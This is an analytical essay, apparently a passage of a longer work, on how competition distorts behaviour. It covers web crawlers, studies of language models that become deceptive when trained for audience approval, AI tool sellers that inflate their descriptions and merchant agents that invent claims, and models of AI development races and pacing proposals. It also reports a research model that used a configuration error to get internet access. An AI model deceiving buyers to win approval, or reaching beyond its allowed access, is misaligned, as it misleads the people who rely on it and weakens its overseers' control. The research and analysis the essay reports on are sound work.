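A limit that protects a server can also make copying the site impractical. In 2025, Wikimedia asked crawlers to download its media files at no more than 25 megabits a second. At that rate, copying all 144 million files would take more than four years if they average 3 megabytes each. HaeB objected that volunteers need to be able to copy everything and start again elsewhere if the foundation ever betrays them. HaeB thinks the threat of volunteers leaving this way is one reason Wikipedia carries no advertising.

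Cloudflare now blocks listed AI crawlers by default and has tested a system that lets sites charge for each page, according to *Web Data Diminishes*. The work done to solve an Anubis puzzle is wasted, but a fee goes to the site. The fee also gives the crawler's owner a reason not to download a page twice. But if a page cost a tenth of a cent, a billion pages would cost $1 million, which a large AI company can easily afford and most universities can't.

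Payment also fails if the crawler can get the content elsewhere. Reddit, which restricts access to its discussions, has accused the AI search company Perplexity of taking them from Google's search results instead. *Web Data Diminishes* gives no figures on whether paid access has reduced the load on any site.

The digital-rights group EFF points out that archives and researchers rely on crawlers too, and suggests that AI companies could get their data from shared suppliers. If ten companies each download a site's 100,000 pages every day, the site answers a million requests a day. A single supplier that fetched only the 1% of pages that had changed would make 1,000. Read the Docs offered to build a similar service that would tell crawlers which files had changed. But AI companies have little reason to save bandwidth that the site pays for, and when Read the Docs wrote about the problem in 2024,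 none had approached it except in reply to a complaint.

### Training a model to please an audience

AI companies train models on text from the web, and their customers use these models to write product descriptions, campaign statements and posts, competing for readers' approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when a model is trained to win that approval. Moloch, a name taken from an Allen Ginsberg poem by way of a Scott Alexander essay, stands for a system that everyone hates and nobody controls (Language Log, *Moloch's bargain*).

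El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales task, a model read a real Amazon product's description and wrote two pitches for the product, under instructions to stay true to the description. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 customers with different biographies, each of whom read both pitches and had to choose one. The researchers trained the model to write more like the pitch that most customers preferred. A second method also trained it to predict the customers' comments. The researchers used 1,024 products for training and 1,024 others for testing.

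In two further tasks that worked the same way, models wrote statements from candidates' biographies and posts from news articles. El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation.

### What the percentages measure

Customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's 56.3% of the time, and the sales figure is the 6.3 percentage points above an even split. Every customer had to buy exactly one product, so total sales didn't rise and one seller's gain was another's loss, as in Pigou's example of advertising.

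To measure deception, El and Zou had GPT-4o judge whether each pitch involved unfair or deceptive business conduct. It flagged 2.28% of Llama's pitches before training and 2.60% afterwards. The 14.0% increase is relative to the starting figure and amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o's own judgments varied by more than that. Over three rounds of checking, the share it flagged before training ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%.

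In the other two tasks, any number or statistic that was not in the source text counted as disinformation. This test would flag a correct figure that the model already knew and miss a false claim that contained no number.

Both headline results also combine figures from different training runs. The table keeps each run's figures together.

| Task and model | Trained on | Margin over an even split | Flagged texts, before → after | Relative change |
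|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | choices | 6.3 points | 2.28% → 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales, Llama | choices and comments | 5.9 points | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Sales, Qwen | choices | 0.1 points | 0.91% → 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Votes, Qwen | choices | 2.4 points | 5.70% → 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Votes, Llama | choices and comments | 4.9 points | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Likes, Qwen | choices and comments | 7.5 points | 1.66% → 4.79% | +188.6% |
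| Likes, Llama | choices and comments | 2.4 points | 7.78% → 5.53% | −28.9% |

Matching the figures weakens the sales result and slightly strengthens the vote result. Across all the tasks, the share of flagged texts rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any one number. But success and deception did not always rise together. Llama won more likes while inventing fewer numbers, and Qwen's pitches became more deceptive without selling noticeably better.

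The results also depend on how the audience is described. When El and Zou used age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misleading sales pitches and populist language still increased, but disinformation in the election task did not increase on average.

In a test of whether the training would work on people, 38 participants compared pitches for 49 products. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that the pitches were more persuasive, but nobody spent money or received a product. One trained model invented a silicone watch case, and a real customer who received something else could return it and leave a bad review.

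Simulated customers also tend to talk at length like helpful assistants and sometimes slip out of the customer's role, according to *Sell More, Play Less* (2026). The choice of simulator can change which model looks best. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) cites a comparison in which models' sales scores under two simulators had a correlation of only 0.24, where 1 means perfect agreement.

### Rivalry or approval?

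El and Zou describe their models as competitors, but the same model wrote both pitches in training. A company with no rivals could get the same result by training a model on its customers' preferences. In the debate experiments, models also learned to fool a judge when they had no opponent, which suggests that training for approval is enough to produce deception. A critic helped to prevent it, but in El and Zou's market no seller could challenge another's claims, so customers had no one to correct them.

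Some evidence suggests that rivalry adds to the problem. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), language models exaggerated and attacked one another mainly when their instructions made the competition explicit. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told AI merchants to be honest but also pressed them to win sales or beat a rival. The merchants made things up 63–80% of the time, depending on the model. Neither study trained its models, so separating the two causes would require training one model on ratings of single pitches and another against a real opponent.

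Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 13 models that ran rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The models' instructions encouraged neither honesty nor deceit. Of the 2,583 emails between the agents, 12.6% were misaligned, mostly because they contained false claims. The odds that an email was misaligned were about 1.6 times as high when its sender was short of stock or had just received a misaligned email. More capable models were no worse than the others.

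### Real tools with inflated descriptions

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, October 2026) tested sellers of real products. Ten data-collection tools competed to answer questions about Amazon products, and another ten competed on questions about Instagram accounts. The researchers had run every tool in advance, so they knew which ones could answer each question. An AI agent wrote each tool's description, with the sole instruction to get the tool chosen more often. AI buyers saw only the descriptions when choosing.

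All five models that acted as sellers claimed more and more in their descriptions, including things the tools couldn't do. With four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild, and buyers often did slightly better than before because the descriptions had become more detailed. Sellers based on Gemini 3.8 Flash exaggerated much more, and by the end their Amazon descriptions contained an average of 4.7 claims contradicted by the seller's own sample of the tool's output, compared with at most 0.8 for the other models.

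The Gemini sellers also copied the most popular descriptions until buyers could hardly tell the tools apart. Buyers then chose the first tool listed 61–79% of the time. On Amazon, their success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random. Buyers chose tools that could answer almost nothing at least a quarter of the time.

Tang and colleagues didn't test a market with a single seller, so they can't say how much of this came from rivalry, though the copying required rivals. Adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their tools return made the Gemini sellers' exaggeration mild, but a vendor that profits from exaggeration has little reason to add that sentence.

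### Harm that the victim can't see

Website owners notice crawlers because they run up a bill or crash the site. Owners can then block them, although this may also shut out archives and people with unusual browsers. Someone who buys a bad tool, however, may never learn that a better one was on the list. A slow site also recovers when the crawlers leave, whereas false tool descriptions remain until somebody rewrites them. Protecting buyers therefore requires someone to detect the false claims.

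For software tools, Tang and colleagues suggest that the marketplace publish what each one actually returns. A marketplace often can't check claims about a physical product, but it does receive complaints. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty based on complaints, which lowers a seller's rating by

penalty = c × (1 + 3.6 × rating) × (complaint rate − 7.5%)

Here c sets the overall severity, and the rating runs from 0 to 1. Complaint rates up to 7.5% carry no penalty, because satisfied customers sometimes complain by mistake. A seller with complaints from 20% of customers is penalized for the 12.5 percentage points above that threshold. The penalty is 4.6 times as severe at the highest rating as at the lowest, because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully and so miss more lies.

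In the simulations, this protected buyers by reducing the sales of low-rated merchants who lied. Merchants became more honest when the software also prompted them to reconsider their behavior after their rating fell, but real sellers could leave that prompt out.

Warranties can also help, but they help less when sellers are short of money. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), adding warranties to a rating system left both buyers and sellers better off. During a price war, however, sellers deceived buyers about as often as they did with ratings alone, because low prices reduced the advantage of being honest.

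## The race to build powerful AI: rivals and a shared margin of safety

A company that rushes to build a very powerful AI system could harm everybody, including its rivals. Like the players in Tullock's contest, AI developers spend heavily to win a prize, but a careless winner may destroy the prize along with much else. Each developer can get ahead by taking risks that reduce the margin of safety they all share.

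### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, tried to describe escalation between countries with two equations. They appear in his *Arms and Insecurity* (1960), published after his death.

change in A's arms = k × B's arms − a × A's arms + g

change in B's arms = l × A's arms − b × B's arms + h

The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons, and a and b measure how strongly the cost of its own weapons restrains it. The grievances, g and h, are reasons to arm even against an unarmed neighbour. The race settles down if a × b is greater than k × l, so that restraint outweighs reaction. If k × l is greater and both countries have grievances, their arms grow without limit.

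Suppose both countries start with 20 units of arms, a restraint of 0.5 and a grievance of 10, and adjust once a year.

| Reaction of each country | a × b | k × l | Arms of each after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 40 | 47 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 93 | 211 | 707 |

Because the condition multiplies the two countries' terms, one country can stop the escalation alone. If A cuts its reaction from 0.6 to 0.2 while B stays at 0.6, k × l drops to 0.12 and the race settles. But A ends up with about 54 units and B with about 85, so A has to accept being behind.

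Richardson said his equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think. The countries in his model do not plan ahead or bargain. The danger in the model also grows as weapons accumulate, whereas an AI developer may cause a disaster simply by finishing too quickly.

### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that danger as a race among n teams to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety finishes first. The probability that its AI works as intended is its own s, whatever the other teams chose. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster that harms everyone.

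A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose first that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. In equilibrium all the teams choose the same s, and each wins one time in n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, t, raises its chance of winning by t ÷ μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of t. The gain equals the cost when

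s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than that. Adding teams lowers s because each team is less likely to win, so it gives up less by being reckless.

The table shows the chance of disaster when μ = 1. At that value, the largest possible difference in skill between two teams gives the more skilled team as big an advantage as dropping every precaution would.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's skill known | Each knows its own skill | Everyone's skill known |
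|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions to make up for it. When every team's skill is public, the risk depends on the leader's margin over the second team. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and e = 1, it can maintain a safety level of 0.3 without being overtaken, because the second team could then win only by dropping every precaution, which would make a disaster certain. If the leader were more careful, the second team would have a reason to overtake it. With e = 0.5, the second team minds losing less, so the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6.

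More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when skill matters much more than haste (μ = 6) and each team knows only its own skill. With e = 0.5, the risk is then 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only low-skilled teams cut corners in this case, and a low-skilled team is unlikely to beat four others.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them and favouring kinds of research in which recklessness adds little speed. They acknowledge that keeping capabilities secret could hinder trust.

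### If one team slows down

Armstrong and colleagues do not work out what happens when only one team decides to be careful, but their model can be used to calculate it. In the first case in the table, two teams with e = 1 know nothing about anyone's skill, and each chooses a safety level of 0.5. The calculation starts from this case and has one team commit to full safety.

If the rival carries on as before, the careful team wins only one time in eight, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 44%. But a rival that sees the commitment can be more careful and still win most of the time. Its best level of safety rises to about 0.82, and the risk of disaster falls to 12%. The careful team's chance of winning safely also rises, from 25% to 33%.

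But the commitment has to be credible. Once the rival has relaxed, the careful team would do best to secretly cut its own safety to about 0.7, and a rival that expects this won't relax as much. The number of teams also matters. With five teams, one that insists on full safety almost never wins, and the other four behave much as they would in a race of four, so the risk drops only from 80% to about 75%.

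So one team's restraint can slow a race if it has few rivals and they can verify that it is holding back. The model assumes all the teams fear the disaster equally and know how safety affects its likelihood. A rival that thinks the danger is imaginary would have no reason to slow down.

### Models that complicate the advice

Armstrong and colleagues model the race as a single choice followed by a single result. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) instead models developers who race over time and copy successful strategies. When someone can win quickly, developers who ignore safety tend to come out ahead, which can harm society and call for regulation. When winning takes a long time, careful developers do better, and in some conditions society would benefit if they took more risks. A rule that suits one kind of race can therefore do harm in another, so a regulator would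 need to know how soon someone could win.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide a budget between safety and performance. Subsidizing one developer heavily enough can make a disaster as unlikely as one wants, because a developer far ahead can spend freely on safety. Helping a developer who is much more worried about safety than its rivals usually reduces the risk too. But helping one that is only somewhat more worried often increases the risk, since the help can intensify the race enough to outweigh the extra caution. Anyone who wants the more responsible company to lead therefore needs to know how much more responsible it is.

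Accidents may also happen long before the race ends. Survivable ones can frighten a developer into being careful, but the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* have no chance to learn from them.

### Deterrence between states

Rivalry can also restrain a racer if the others can stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that this already applies to states that seek superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. A state with sole control of such a system might dominate the others, and one that lost control of it might endanger them, so its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project in either case. They could start with spying, move on to cyberattacks that spoil training, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction,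 by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

Suppose a state values dominance at 100 and would lose 50 if its rivals sabotaged the attempt. Trying is worthwhile unless the rivals can stop it at least two times in three. The threat of sabotage works only if rivals can see what the state is doing, so Hendrycks and colleagues want more transparency about data centres. They also want the centres placed far from cities and states to spell out how they would respond to a dangerous project.

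The nuclear analogy is weakest on visibility. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but a data centre looks the same whether it is serving chatbots or training a system that could upset the balance of power. Much of the progress also comes from better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect. States would also have to agree on how much progress is too much. A rival that waits for proof may act too late, but acting sooner risks starting a war over a false alarm.

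Sabotage also only delays a project. A state can rebuild, hide the next project better and harden its defences, which makes a second attack less likely to succeed. Some threats are also hard to believe, because a government that would face retaliation for bombing a data centre may decide to live with the risk the centre poses, and the state building it knows this. The argument is most convincing for a large, slow project that spies can follow for months. Even then, the threat of sabotage deters a state from running far ahead but gives none of the states a reason to be careful about what they build together.

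### Competing to be careful

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition between companies can improve safety. He concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a race to the bottom, driven by commercial incentives, makes AI's risks worse. He proposes a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a precaution is practical, putting pressure on others to copy it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how hiring can encourage rival AI companies to adopt responsible practices. Many recruits join Anthropic because of one such practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

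Amodei admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, which can offer recruits more, but that a company that stays in the lead speeds up the whole field. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, whether that is a good trade depends on how much more careful the leader is than its rivals. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, but he runs the company, so his judgment alone can't settle the question.

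This competition also rewards only the precautions that outsiders can see. A recruit can find out whether a company publishes risk reports, but can hardly tell whether its next model is safe. A company might therefore compete on the reports and save money on other precautions, as the sellers of AI tools did when buyers saw only descriptions.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley gives a reason for staying in the race. If a company thinks fast development has about an 80% chance of turning out well with itself in front, but only 60% with someone else in front, it has reason not to stop alone, even if it would prefer everyone to slow down. The reasoning holds, but every company can use it. If three rivals each believe they are the most careful, at least two are wrong, and all three keep racing.

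### Pauses after accidents, and one without

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed to slow everyone down.

OpenAI then slowed down alone, though not entirely by choice. In August it stopped some of its training after an autonomous cyberattack, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). In September one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It had resumed by 24 October, after overhauling its security, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

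Competitors also began to talk about slowing down together. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting. Amodei published his first essay that weekend. The newsletter *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reported that by the same night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. Agreeing in public requires almost nothing of a company, and Altman had already raised the idea, so the agreement is only weak evidence of the race to the top.

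On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no accident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to work that includes alignment.

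Amodei calls a six-week pause in pretraining very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But the pause hardly slows the field, because the research that improves models continues. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

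Anthropic's 42-day delay therefore gives the world perhaps three extra days. This is strong evidence that one company can't slow the race much by delaying a single stage of its work. It is a poor measure of whether the delay was worthwhile, since the stated purpose was a safer model. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, Anthropic raised s, its level of safety precautions, which helps everyone if Anthropic wins and the six weeks do improve safety.

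Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that after such a public promise, an employee would probably expose the company if it was using the delay as cover. Both commenters were guessing, and rivals deciding whether to relax have little more evidence than they did.

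### Waiting before using a new model

AI systems now help build their successors, so a developer can also slow down by not using its newest model for that work. Amodei proposes a law that would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

Lifland estimated how much such rules would delay two milestones if the rules stayed in force as AI took over more of the research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

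| Waiting period | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automatable | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | about 2 months later (60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months later (60–90 days) | 126 days later |

The wait applies to each new model, so its effects add up and can exceed the wait itself. The effects stay modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from one group's model of how AI progress speeds up further AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also describes the uncertainty as high.

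Lifland thinks a 14-day wait is useful practice. The mathematician Olle Häggström is much more critical. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the race to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Anthropic should stop the car, but is offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. They disagree partly about how much time safety needs. Gould and Bostock point out that in his first essay, Amodei hoped pacing would provide an extra year or two. All the waits in the table are far shorter.

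### Limits that apply to everyone

A shared limit would keep a careful company from falling behind, but it has to be based on something all the companies can measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until people were better able to understand and monitor AI systems.

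Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this limit would be good but others would be better. Pachocki himself noted that scores are difficult to compare across companies and don't reflect progress made after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues say developers could also game the limit. For example, they might build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would make it worse at predicting ordinary text but no less powerful. Companies would get little reassurance from a limit their rivals could evade in private.

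On 29 September 2026, six of the companies joined President Trump in a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord does not limit how fast they develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. In early December, the White House gave the companies until the end of the month to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters.

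Audits could still help a company that wants to slow down. In the two-team calculation above, caution works much better when the rival can see it, and an auditor's report would be more convincing than a chief executive's essay. But a company can leave a voluntary accord whenever the race gets close, which is when its rivals most need to know what it will do.

### The United States and China

Even if all American companies agreed to slow down, they would still face competitors in China. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. That is roughly the longest the United States could delay on its own before China caught up, assuming China kept its pace and didn't steal American models. Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

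Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, and that the United States will therefore probably need an agreement with China. He would have American developers pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that they are serious, and then negotiate hard. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have them resume as slowly as they could without losing.

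The pause is a bet that a visible sacrifice will change what the other side does. In the two-team calculation, the sacrifice works because the rival fears a disaster as much as the careful team does. It would fail if China's leaders thought the danger was exaggerated or used the pause to catch up. Lifland allows for that by making the pause temporary, though the lead lost in the meantime might be hard to regain.

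The two governments have so far agreed on much less. In his second essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. After the two presidents met in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

A hotline could lower the reaction terms in Richardson's equations if it lets one government explain an accident before the other takes it for an attack. It could also make sabotage by mistake less likely, which matters if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that states will threaten each other's data centres. But it doesn't commit either country to slow down. To reassure a rival that a pause is genuine, each country would have to let the other check how its data centres are being used, and nothing announced by early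 December 2026 provides for that.
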